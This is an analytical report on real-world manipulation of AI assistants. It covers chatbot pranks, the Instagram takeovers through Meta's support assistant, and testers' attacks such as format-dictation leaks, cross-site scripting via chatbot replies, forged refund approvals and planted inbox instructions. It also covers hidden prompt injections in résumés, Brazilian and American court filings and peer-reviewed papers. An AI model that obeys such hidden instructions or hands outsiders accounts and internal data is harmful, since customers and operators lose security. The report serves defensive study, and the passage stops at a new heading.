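The McDonald's story has much less evidence behind it. The company's customer-service chatbot is also said to have written code on request, but the story has circulated without a chat log, a company statement or a reporter who reproduced the behavior. It has still come to be treated as fact. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), a post on the blog of the AI security company NeuralTrust, presents it as something McDonald's "found out" in April 2026 and cites DEV Community, a site where programmers publish their own posts. The post then treats the Chipotle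 case as confirmation of a risk to the whole industry. Companies that sell protection against such failures have a reason to believe in them, and readers who see the story on several of their blogs may mistake repetition for independent evidence.

A genuine screenshot can also mislead, because it may not show earlier messages in the conversation or how many previous conversations failed. Trying to reproduce the result helps only if it is done quickly, before the operator can change the prompt. The Autopian could not reproduce the Chevrolet results, which was equally consistent with a fake screenshot and a corrected prompt.

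### What the operators lost

No user in these cases got goods or money. The Chevrolet customer never received the Tahoe, the 80% discount ended in a refunded deposit, and DPD's chatbot gave its user only insults. A penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) recalled in TechTarget being unimpressed by the Chevrolet story and others like it, because each stayed within one chat session and caused the company only a little embarrassment.

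The embarrassment is real, but its financial cost is hard to estimate. The one-dollar Tahoe drew twenty million views, but none of the reports connects that attention to a lost sale. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, responded by praising the "incredible opportunities" of generative AI. Fullpath gained a record of thousands of manipulation attempts to test its chatbots against.

The clearest direct loss among these cases involved a customer who didn't manipulate the chatbot. In 2026 a man asked BMW Toronto what it would pay for his 2021 BMW X3. Its chatbot, Quinn, offered $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. When he countered with $28,000, Quinn called that reasonable too, according to The Autopian. The dealership withdrew the offer, explaining that the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. After the broadcaster CBC got in touch, the dealership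 reinstated the original figure, at an extra cost of about $7,000, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026). The customer's honesty probably made the error expensive, because a dealer looks worse refusing to pay someone who took its offer at face value than dismissing a prankster who demands a one-dollar car.

Both kinds of promise still needed a person to carry them out, which gave the operator time to refuse. The penetration tester's opinion has since "changed dramatically". An assistant that can act on an account directly gives the operator no such time, as the takeovers of Instagram accounts later showed.

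### The attempts nobody counts

We can't tell from these cases how often people try to manipulate chatbots, or how often they fail. Fullpath gave a figure of 3,000 attempts, and such counts are rare, but it didn't say how many succeeded. Either thirty successes (1%) or three (0.1%) could have produced the same handful of viral posts. The users were also unusual, because a joke on social media had drawn them there, whereas the shoppers Horwitz normally sees ask about brake lights and service appointments.

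Press reports of manipulated chatbots are a biased sample. People rarely share failed attempts, so manipulation seems to succeed more often than it does. But successes can also go unreported, because a customer who gets a modest discount out of a chatbot has every reason to keep quiet, and the shop may never notice. Unlike pranksters, people after money mostly don't want an audience, so the public record is probably weakest on the manipulation that costs operators most.

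## Case reports: support assistants that can change accounts and data

The Chevrolet dealership's chatbot could agree to sell a car for a dollar, but it could not complete the sale. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its support assistant the power to carry out requests itself. In April and May 2026, outsiders used the assistant to take over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts.

### The Instagram takeovers

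Meta built the assistant because people who lost their accounts to hackers had complained for years that they could not reach anyone at the company. Account owners alleged in a *Class Action Complaint* (2024) that Meta had "decimated" its customer support team in the layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023. They cited a letter in which state attorneys general reported that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a single year.

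Meta previewed its AI support assistant in December 2025 and launched it in most of its markets in March 2026. Meta (2026) promised help at any hour, typically in under five seconds. On Facebook, the assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings as well as answer questions, and Meta planned to extend those abilities to Instagram. It had also begun to help people who could not log in to either service, starting with "select cases in the US and Canada".

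The takeovers began around 17 April, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), and Meta discovered them on 31 May, 44 days later. The attackers disguised their location to appear near the account's owner. They asked the assistant for help with the account and gave their own email address, and Meta's system sent the means of resetting the password there.

Some people knew about the weakness well before Meta did. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) repeats 404 Media's report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. If that is right, either nobody exploited it for several weeks or the attacks began earlier than Meta says. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for exploiting it spread through several Telegram channels on 31 May, along with a video that pro-Iranian hackers had posted.

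That weekend, attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House, which had been dormant since 2017, and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The cosmetics retailer Sephora also lost its account. Other attackers seem to have wanted money. Short account names sell for high prices, and the hackers claimed to have taken several worth more than half a million dollars in total. Nobody has confirmed that figure, but even a small part of it would be far more than the pranksters and bargain hunters could have gotten from a shop's chatbot.

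Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that she got her account back in five to ten minutes. She is well known in the industry, so her case may not be typical. Other owners told 404 Media, which broke the story in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, that they had no way to reach a human about their problem.

Meta switched the assistant off on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled outstanding password reset links. It also made everyone with a potentially affected account prove their identity before logging in again. Meta spokesman Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) cites reports from later that week that takeovers were continuing. Both the announcement and the reports may be accurate, since blocking new attacks does not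 remove an attacker who already has the new password.

Meta's shares fell by more than 5%. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) attributes the fall to the incident, but also notes that investors were already worried about the company's spending on AI. The fall is therefore a poor measure of what the takeovers cost.

### What the figure of 20,225 includes

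Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general that it had counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta called the total an upper bound because the real owners may have done some of the resets.

The 20,225 victims seem likely to have been spread worldwide, with perhaps a third of them in the United States. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats them all as Americans, but the Maine form gives a total without limiting it to Americans, and separately lists 30 residents of Maine. Meta reported 37 in Nebraska. The two states have about 1% of the American population, so if all the victims were American and spread evenly, the states should have had about 200 victims instead of 67. This estimate is rough, since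 attackers who wanted famous or short names did not choose their victims at random.

Early reports also conflicted on whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. It requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. On 1 June, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address let the attackers complete two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security the same day, the hackers said their method failed on any account with two-factor authentication turned on. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its story to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts without getting into them.

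The hackers' statement is the best evidence that two-factor authentication worked, because they had no reason to play down their own method. Tangermann may have mistaken the code that the system emailed during a reset for the second factor. Meta's filing is consistent with the hackers' statement but adds less support than it seems to, because Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication. Its total would have left out any protected account that an attacker got into.

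### Meta and its critics on the cause

Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". The system should have sent a reset link only if the email address given in the request matched the one on the account, but it sent the link without properly comparing them. A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that some internal checks had failed, but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself" (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

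Critics blamed the decision to give a chatbot such powers. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". The programmer Simon Willison commented on the 404 Media story in a blog post of the same title (2026). He thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole recovery process in a way that allowed one-step takeovers.

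Some experts explained the attack as persuasion. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. Other experts told Reuters it was a kind of prompt injection.

The filing gives little evidence that persuasion caused the failure. By Meta's account, the system would have sent the link to anyone who supplied an address, however they phrased the request. The request in the video was short and polite, and it contained no argument or false claim of authority. The failure resembles the one at the kettle shop, where the order system returned a stranger's details because nobody had programmed it to compare the order with the account. Meta's planned repair also suggests that persuasion was not the cause, since the company promised to fix the comparison of email addresses before relaunching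 the tool and did not mention retraining the model.

However, the filing makes the faulty code look less separate from the assistant than Meta suggests. Its first paragraph on the cause places the vulnerability in "an AI-assisted account recovery system", and Meta later reports that disabling the assistant took the vulnerable code out of service. If Instagram's ordinary reset form had used the same code, disabling the assistant would not have been enough. Most likely, the code served only the assistant, or outsiders could reach it only through the assistant. People also began discussing the weakness in the month Meta launched the tool worldwide, which fits this explanation.

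Much of the disagreement comes from what each side means by "the tool". If Meta means the language model, the filing supports its claim that the tool worked properly, because nothing in the letter suggests that the model disobeyed an instruction. If the tool is the whole product, including the code for sending reset links, it did not work properly. Westnedge and Willison were judging the product, and their criticism is consistent with Meta's explanation, which describes in more detail the access control that Westnedge found missing.

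It is unclear whether the assistant added a new address to the account's records. Krebs on Security and 404 Media describe attackers asking it to link a new address to the account, but Meta mentions only a link sent to an address "not previously associated with the account". If the assistant could add an address first, that address might have passed a later check against the addresses on file. The planned repair would then need to cover adding addresses as well as resets.

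The check cannot help people who are locked out because they have lost the mailbox they signed up with, since it sends links only to the address on file. Instagram's older procedure for such cases could take weeks, according to a security blog that Krebs on Security quotes. Meta seems to have relied partly on other signs of identity. Its December preview praised the system's ability to recognise familiar devices and locations, and the fact that the attackers disguised their location suggests that the system took it into account. But anyone can make a connection appear to come from another city for a few dollars a month, so location is weak evidence of who is asking.

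In its March announcement, Meta had also credited its newer AI systems with stopping an account takeover after they detected a login from a new location, followed by a password change and profile edits. The attackers' disguised location would have hidden the first sign, but Meta has not explained why the password changes and profile edits on the defaced accounts did not trigger an alert.

Before the Instagram takeovers, account owners were already suing Meta in a class action over hacked Facebook accounts. In April 2026 the company argued in that case that its terms do not guarantee access to an account, according to MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026). After the takeovers, Meta filed breach notices in at least Maine, Vermont and Nebraska, and set 19 June as the date for notifying users.

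### Replies that reached the user unfiltered

Security testers have found missing checks in other companies' assistants. Their reports describe the software in more detail than Meta's letter does. Usually, no customer was harmed in the cases they describe.

In August 2025, the news site Cybernews reported that its researchers had got Lena, the support chatbot of the computer maker Lenovo, to include web code in a reply. If a web page inserts outside text without first removing or disabling any code in it, the browser may run that code. The code in Lena's reply could therefore run in the browser of a human support agent who took over the conversation, and send the researchers the cookie that kept the agent logged in. Anyone with that cookie might have been able to enter the support system as the agent.

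Web developers call this cross-site scripting and have known about it since around 2000. The usual defence is to convert the characters that mark code so that the browser shows them as ordinary text. Lenovo's software evidently did not do this with its own chatbot's output, although a stranger could influence that output. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and secured the system before Cybernews published.

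Ayoub El Yadini of the French security company Quarkslab tested a client's support assistant in its pre-production environment, where software is tested before release. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports more than 200 attempts to make the assistant reveal how it worked. The first 129 asked it in various ways to disclose something about itself, and all of them failed. El Yadini then began dictating the format of the reply instead of asking for information, and the second such attempt produced a leak.

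The assistant then revealed its internal components, the tools it could call, the output of its safety classifier and procedures written for support staff. It never revealed its system prompt. The client's defence consisted of instructions about which questions to refuse, and no software checked the replies before they went out. El Yadini does not blame LangChain, the popular programming framework the client had used to build the assistant, and considers filtering the output the only lasting fix.

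A tester who stopped after a hundred attempts would have reported that the assistant refused everything. The eventual success came from a different kind of request and had little to do with repetition, although even if each of the first 129 attempts had a 0.5% chance of working, all of them would fail about half the time. Quarkslab then reproduced the flaw in a mock-up of a fictional health insurer, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini because it did not know which model the client used. The mock-up shows how the flaw works, but El Yadini warns against using it to estimate success rates.

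El Yadini's remedy may be less complete than he suggests. A filter can easily recognise and block raw tool output, but it is more likely to miss a staff procedure that the model has rewritten as a friendly paragraph, because that looks much like any other answer. The client could avoid this by not giving a customer-facing assistant access to the staff procedures.

### Requests from people nobody had identified

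In December 2025 the British security company Pen Test Partners reported flaws in the chatbot on the website of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator. A filter screened each new message, but the server did not check whether the user had altered earlier ones. The testers used this to extract the chatbot's system prompt. They also got the chatbot to display code in their own browser, and found that the server did not properly verify the numbers identifying each conversation. They did not show that any other customer's data had leaked.

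Eurostar handled the report badly. The testers wrote in June through the company's published channel for security reports and got no answer. When they followed up through LinkedIn, a Eurostar manager suggested that some people might see their approach as blackmail. Eurostar had lost the original message while moving its reporting channel to an outside provider. It eventually fixed the flaws. A company with a slow reporting channel stays exposed for longer, whichever model it uses.

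The broadest set of findings comes from Inti De Ceukelaire, a Belgian hacker and founding member of Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. He presented his work on customer-service agents at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, in August 2026. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the work earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends, without automated scanning tools.

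Many of the flaws were in how assistants verified identity. Some assistants accepted instructions by email without verifying who sent them, so an outsider could act on a customer's account and sometimes receive the reply as well. Others limited how often someone could guess a verification code, but the attacker could reset the count. A telephone system might count guesses separately from the chat window, or not count them at all. In one case the researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a social security number. There are 10,000 possibilities, so that check protects an account only if the system stops callers after a few wrong guesses.

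In another case, one part of the software treated an email address as the attacker's and another part treated the same address as the victim's, so the assistant returned the victim's profile to the attacker. Programmers can prevent this by converting every address to a standard form once, before any other component uses it.

Some of De Ceukelaire's other techniques depended on how a language model treats text. An assistant that reads a shared inbox could take a stranger's note as an instruction and apply it to later messages. One that searches the company's website for answers could repeat a discount code that a visitor had made up in a forum comment. In another example, the attacker forged an earlier exchange in which the company seemed to have approved a $4,200 refund.

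He also targeted the people who supervise these systems. A support agent may see a harmless message while the assistant processes a different version of it, just as a recruiter may see a résumé without its hidden text. An agent who reads only the visible version before approving the assistant's draft has not checked what the assistant acted on. At Lenovo, too, the attack worked through the human agent. Human reviewers rely on the same software to display the evidence, though operators often treat them as the last safeguard.

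The bounties show that companies accepted at least some of these reports as real flaws, though the $50,000 total does not show how many companies paid or how serious each flaw was. Google declined to fix a related weakness that De Ceukelaire reported in the assistant in its Chrome browser. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's article leaves most of the companies unnamed, mixes confirmed cases with illustrations, and does not give the number of assistants that withstood De Ceukelaire's attempts. Intigriti also earns its revenue from companies that want testing.

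### How much was the model's fault?

One way to apportion blame between the model and the software around it is to imagine changing one at a time. In the first scenario, each operator keeps its model and adds the missing check. In the second, each keeps its software and installs a model that nobody can manipulate.

| Assistant | What outsiders obtained | Missing check | Would a model immune to manipulation have been enough? |
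|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Control of accounts | Comparing the email address with the account | No |
| Lenovo's Lena | Possible access to an agent's session | Neutralising code before display | Probably |
| Eurostar | System prompt; code in the testers' own browser | Checking earlier messages and conversation numbers | Only for some of the flaws |
| Quarkslab's client | Internal set-up and staff procedures | Filtering replies | Probably |
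| De Ceukelaire's targets | Customer data, control of accounts | Verifying senders; counting attempts per account | Only for some of the flaws |

The Instagram case is the clearest. An owner who has lost access to an old mailbox and an attacker who wants the account can send the assistant the same message. However well the model understands language, it cannot tell from the message alone which of them sent it. Identifying the owner requires other evidence, such as a code sent to a known phone, which ordinary software can check without the model.

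At Lenovo and at Quarkslab's client, the model produced something it should have withheld, so a better model would probably have helped. Still, the operators had less reason to expect perfect behaviour from a model than from a routine that neutralises web code in every reply. The forged approvals and planted instructions in De Ceukelaire's work are the strongest examples of a weakness in the model itself, which cannot reliably tell where text comes from. No standard web-security check fully compensates for that weakness, but an operator can still require a valid approval in its own records before transferring any money.

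The language model made some of these mistakes more serious. Meta's assistant answered in seconds at any hour, so attackers could repeat a successful request thousands of times without waiting for a person. A human agent might have hesitated before giving a stranger the Obama White House account, although attackers have often talked human agents into similar mistakes.

These cases are therefore better evidence that operators were badly prepared than that users are good at manipulating language models. De Ceukelaire needed years of experience with email and web security to find the flaws. Most of the Instagram attackers probably needed very little skill, because they could copy the method from a video.

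## Field evidence: manipulated job applications, schoolwork, court filings and papers

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ, and their software flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text that seemed meant to influence a screener. Nobody knows how often customers try to manipulate chatbots, but attempts in files are easier to count because the hidden text stays there for anyone who looks. Hidden text also stays in essays, court filings and scientific papers, although nobody has searched those as systematically.

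A hidden line in a file shows that someone tried to influence the software, or used a template made by someone who did, but not that the software's output changed. Zhang and colleagues had no record of which applicants got interviews, and they chose not to test the hidden text on working systems.

### What applicants hide

The résumés came from two datasets. The software flagged 1.19% of the 83,277 files dated July 2024 to November 2025 from a candidate-matching product, and 0.91% of the 113,405 files dating back to July 2019 from several employers' applicant-tracking systems.

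Data injection alone, meaning hidden text that contains no instructions, accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the candidate-matching dataset and 95.7% in the applicant-tracking dataset. Applicants most often hid lists of skills. Others hid certificates, descriptions of past jobs, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The study didn't check whether applicants had the skills they listed, so some of this text may be true.

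The remaining résumés contained instruction injection, meaning explicit orders to the AI. The percentages imply about 94 such résumés in the candidate-matching dataset and 45 in the applicant-tracking dataset, or about one in 1,400 overall, which is much rarer than the headline figure of 1%. The rate is higher in the candidate-matching dataset, at about one in 880. Zhang and colleagues see that difference as a sign of possible growth, but the applicant-tracking dataset includes several years in which few employers had a language model that could have followed an order.

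The orders were not sophisticated. About 60% combined several well-known tricks, and about 28% were bare requests. The researchers found no examples of the computer-optimised text, usually gibberish to a reader, that academic attackers use. The applicants seem to be copying methods that circulate online. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study, mentions free templates and tutorials on TikTok and YouTube. One of the researchers adds that some applicants may not have known their template contained hidden text.

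The count includes false alarms and misses some hidden text. From a sample checked by hand, the researchers estimated that about 14% of the flagged résumés were innocent, often flagged because of decorative text or leftovers from file conversion. That came to about 110 false alarms in the part of the candidate-matching data that they also ran through a second detector. The second detector caught 41 résumés with hidden text that the first had missed, so the false alarms outnumbered the known misses. The researchers also read 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. They call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but a clean sample of 100 is weak evidence of how conservative it is. That result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would put the true figure near 4%.

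### Whether the practice is growing

Measured rates fell in the most recent period, which does not support the claim in the paper's abstract and conclusion that the practice has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the applicant-tracking data, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the candidate-matching data, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

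By the researchers' estimate, the number of such résumés did rise, because hireEZ was handling many more résumés overall. Kingery reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025, presumably meaning counts. If the count rose sevenfold while the rate fell by a third, hireEZ's total must have grown about tenfold. The higher count still matters to whoever has to check these résumés.

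The long series also shows that much of this behaviour is older than language models. Applicants were already hiding skills and job-related text in 2019 to manipulate ordinary keyword searches. The rate did not change in 2023, although ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2024 jump to publicity about prompt injection, and the later fall to applicants' fear of being caught. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tests neither, and a change in which employers' files were included in the dataset could have produced a similar curve.

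### Industries and roles

The technology and media industry had the most flagged résumés, 279 in the candidate-matching data and 180 in the applicant-tracking data, mainly because it has so many applicants. Its rates, about 1.26% and 1.04%, were close to average. Entertainment and real estate had higher rates, but those rates were based on 13 or fewer cases.

Among job functions, engineering and information technology also had many cases but fairly ordinary rates. Marketing and project management had higher rates in both datasets. Hiding a list of skills takes about as much expertise as changing a font. If it required technical knowledge, engineers should stand out more than they do.

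Applicants with master's degrees had slightly higher rates than those with bachelor's degrees (1.26% against 1.07% in the candidate-matching data). Those with doctorates had the lowest rate, around 0.6%, but that figure rests on only twelve résumés across both datasets. Rates were above average for entry-level and executive candidates and below average for managers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that competition for first jobs and the high stakes of executive ones explain this. The differences are so small that an employer would learn almost nothing from them about an individual applicant.

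### Why other figures are so much higher

Other published figures range from 1% to 41%. Two come from an October 2025 New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, reported hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. The 41% comes from a survey of job seekers that Greenhouse published in late 2025.

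| Origin | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| hireEZ data | Résumés with hidden text that looks deliberate | About 1% |
| Greenhouse, platform estimate | Résumés containing "a trick" | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup | Résumés with hidden text, among those scanned with AI | About 10% |
| Greenhouse, survey | Job seekers who said they had done it | 41% |

Part of the gap between 1% and 10% is probably due to different definitions. ManpowerGroup's figure covers hidden text in general, while hireEZ's software is meant to exclude accidental cases. But even before those are excluded, only about 2% of résumés at hireEZ contain text that looks hidden, so the definitions explain only about a factor of two. The remaining factor of five must come from different applicants, a different choice of which résumés to scan, or a more sensitive detector. ManpowerGroup has not published enough detail to determine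 which.

The survey measures how many people admit to hiding text, and one person can send a hundred applications and hide text in only one of them. Even so, for 41% of applicants to have done it and only 1% of résumés to contain it, those applicants would have to use it in only about one application in 40. Some may have tried it once and stopped. Others may have said yes because they had copied keywords from a job advertisement into the visible part of a résumé, which many career advisers recommend. For an employer deciding how many files to check, the 1% from hireEZ is the best of these figures, because the researchers published their method and checked part of the results by hand.

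### Applicants who say it worked

The Times article also includes the best-known success story. A recent graduate applied for roughly 60 psychology jobs with an ordinary résumé and got one interview. She then added hidden instructions to the résumé, applied for roughly 30 more jobs, and got six interviews. A medical business hired her.

If the hidden text did nothing, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 200 tries. But Greenhouse processes some 300 million applications a year. If 1% of those used a trick, and each person using one sent 30 applications, there would be 100,000 such people, and about 500 of them would see a result like hers through luck alone. Reporters are more likely to hear from those 500 than from the rest. She also applied at a later date and may have changed other things about her applications.

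The other cases in the article had mixed results. A London technology consultant was invited to five interviews within days of adding hidden text, but at least one recruiter rejected him after discovering it. A 23-year-old who had got the idea from TikTok did not get the job. A recruiter at the e-commerce company Commercetools finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates. ManpowerGroup acknowledged that it discovers some hidden instructions only after they have passed its checks, but this is not evidence that those candidates ranked any higher.

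Neil Gong, a co-author of the hireEZ study, told Kingery that a few years ago such attacks "would have been completely effective". The study did not measure the attacks' effects, so it cannot support this claim. The claim also fits poorly with the study's data, in which over 90% of the attempts contained no instructions for the model to follow.

### Schoolwork

One documented case from schools did involve changed marks, but it predates ChatGPT. In September 2020 The Verge reported on Edgenuity, an online-learning company whose software marked short written answers for many American schools. A twelve-year-old got 50 out of 100 on his first assignment. The mark had arrived instantly, so his mother, a history professor, concluded that no person had read the answers. They worked out that the software checked for keywords. He began writing a couple of sentences followed by a loose list of relevant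 words, and got full marks.

Edgenuity's help pages explained that for some questions, an answer with at least one expected keyword earned 100%. Other students told The Verge that they used similar tricks. This was data injection using visible text, against a program that did not use a language model. Instant marks made it easy because students could test a guess about the grader within seconds. The trick also depended on nobody reading the answers, since any teacher who did would have noticed the list of keywords.

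There are few well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 in which hidden text changed a student's mark at a known school. A co-author of the hireEZ study named electronic exams among the systems at risk, but only as a possibility. The small number of cases is weak evidence that students aren't trying, because schools keep marks and disciplinary cases confidential, and a teacher who finds a hidden line in an essay will usually deal with the student privately. Examples of teachers using hidden text are easier to find. Some hide an odd requirement in an assignment, which then turns up in the essays of students who pasted the whole assignment into a chatbot.

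### Fines in Brazil

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers who had hidden an instruction in a worker's claim for any AI that read it to contest the claim only superficially and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin's article for the Mato Grosso state bar association, describes the ruling in detail. The fine was about 84,250 reais, 10% of the amount claimed. The judge held that the attempt was punishable whether or not any AI had read the text.

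Contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so the more natural target of the hidden instruction was software that the opposing lawyer might use to draft a defence. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) instead presents it as a message to the court's AI. The ruling allowed for both targets. The defendant never responded to the claim, so there was no defence for the hidden text to weaken.

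Accounts differ on who discovered the hidden text. According to Sagin, the court found it while examining the file and revealed it by changing the font colour. The labour court that developed Galileu, the AI tool used in Parauapebas, credits the tool. The AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) reproduces that court's statement in translation. According to the statement, Galileu detected the hidden passage, warned the user and kept the passage out of its processing. The judge then examined the text himself before acting.

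The ruling supports the second account on the main point. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, who cite the ruling by page in a paper in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), say the text was discovered when the court processed the claim through Galileu. Both accounts can be true if the judge changed the text's colour to check the tool's warning. The report that Galileu also blocked the text is harder to confirm because it comes from the court that built the tool.

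More cases followed quickly:

- In May a civil court in São Paulo ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a claim, according to the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026).
- In June a judge in the state of Paraíba imposed fines totalling 32,800 reais, PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reports.
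- Also in June, the bar association in Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer while it investigated a similar filing, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026).
- In July a labour court in Bahia sanctioned a lawyer after Galileu reportedly detected another attempt. The source is an AI-generated summary, the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

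By September the practice had reached Brazil's Supreme Court, where a lawyer for a defendant accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on government buildings had hidden commands in a petition. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the lawyer admitted it and said he had acted out of "anguish". Justice Cristiano Zanin, who voted for a fine, denied using AI to prepare votes. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, puts the fine at 5,000 reais, about a seventeenth of the one in Parauapebas. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reported a Supreme Court fine on 3 November, possibly the same one.

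Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, concluded in a technical note that the risk is no longer merely hypothetical, and listed the many places in a filing where an instruction could appear (CNJ, 2026). The cases support this conclusion about attempts, but they can't show how common attempts are, because they include only those that were caught, and Brazilian courts receive millions of filings a year. The cluster of cases within six months may reflect more attempts, or judges may have started looking for them after Parauapebas made the news.

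Brazil could find out more by auditing Codex, a national archive that, Sagin notes, already held 3.6 billion court documents as plain text in 2023. Sagin expects that any audit would easily find hidden commands in it. That is probably right for commands addressed to an AI, since they look strange in a petition whatever their colour. But plain text does not record colour or font size, so an auditor would need the original files to tell hidden arguments from visible ones.

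Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino worry more about undetected attempts than about the ones that led to fines. They argue that a hidden instruction's success proves that the court accepted the AI's output uncritically and broke its duty of human supervision. This goes too far, because a conscientious judge might read an AI summary closely, find it consistent and well reasoned, and still not know that a hidden line had made it leave out the other side's best document. To notice the omission, the judge would have to read the original filing as well, which the summary was meant to avoid.

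### A Connecticut court that used no AI

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court hid instructions in tiny white type telling any AI to agree with his filing. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, he wanted to reverse an earlier denial of one of his motions. Judge Walter Spader sanctioned him on 6 August 2026, in what appears to be the first American ruling of its kind.

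The plaintiff's prompt injection was meant for AI software, but the court does not use AI to review filings. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, somebody at the court found the injection after noticing that two documents had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, identify that person as the judge, who was reading on paper. The passage of the ruling that Berman (2026) quotes in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* attributes the discovery only to "the Court".

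Ward dates the filing to 24 July, while Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* gives 26 July. The hidden text was in two docket entries, so both dates could be right, and the difference doesn't affect the case.

Elliott told 404 Media that the text was an "audit" to find out whether the court was using AI. He saw two possible outcomes. Either no AI would read the filing and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI would read it and its response would reveal that the court was using AI. Instead, a person found the text. It was also badly suited to an audit, because a recommendation in his favour from an AI that obeyed it would look the same as one from a court persuaded by his case. To detect AI use, the text should have asked for something harmless and recognisable.

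404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT denied the motion and, when asked, reported that it had noticed and ignored the hidden text. This was one trial of one product, and a model's account of what influenced it is not reliable evidence. Even less has been reported about the text's effect on a court.

The judge let the lawsuit continue but withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott objected that a clerk would scan the paper filings anyway, and that the scan might pick up faint grey text. His objection is reasonable for grey text, but white text would not show up on the printed page.

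### Papers written for AI reviewers

Scientists have also hidden prompts in their papers to influence peer review. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review submitted papers, and some reviewers hand the work to a chatbot, often against the rules. On 1 July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei, which Ward cites, reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) contained short hidden prompts asking for a favourable review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science.

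The 17 preprints Nikkei found are few beside the tens of thousands that appear every month. Nikkei did not search a random sample, so its figure cannot be used to estimate a rate, and it did not show that any review had changed. One author, at KAIST in South Korea, called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw a paper. Another, at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended it as a check on lazy reviewers who use AI. This defence has the same weakness as Elliott's, because a request for praise benefits the author when it works and does not expose any reviewer who used AI.

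ICML, one of the conferences affected, responded in the summer of 2025 by declaring such prompts scientific misconduct. The following year, its organisers added their own invisible instructions to the papers they sent out for review, for any language model to include certain unusual phrases in its review. In March 2026 they announced that nearly 800 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models contained the phrases. They rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by those reviewers.

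Hidden text clearly had an effect there, since hundreds of reviewers' chatbots followed it and the reviewers did not notice. The success rate is unknown, because other chatbots may have ignored the instruction and other reviewers may have spotted the phrases and deleted them. The organisers' instruction was also innocuous, and a chatbot that will add an odd phrase to a review might still refuse to recommend a bad paper.

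## Controlled experiments on grading tools and hiring screeners

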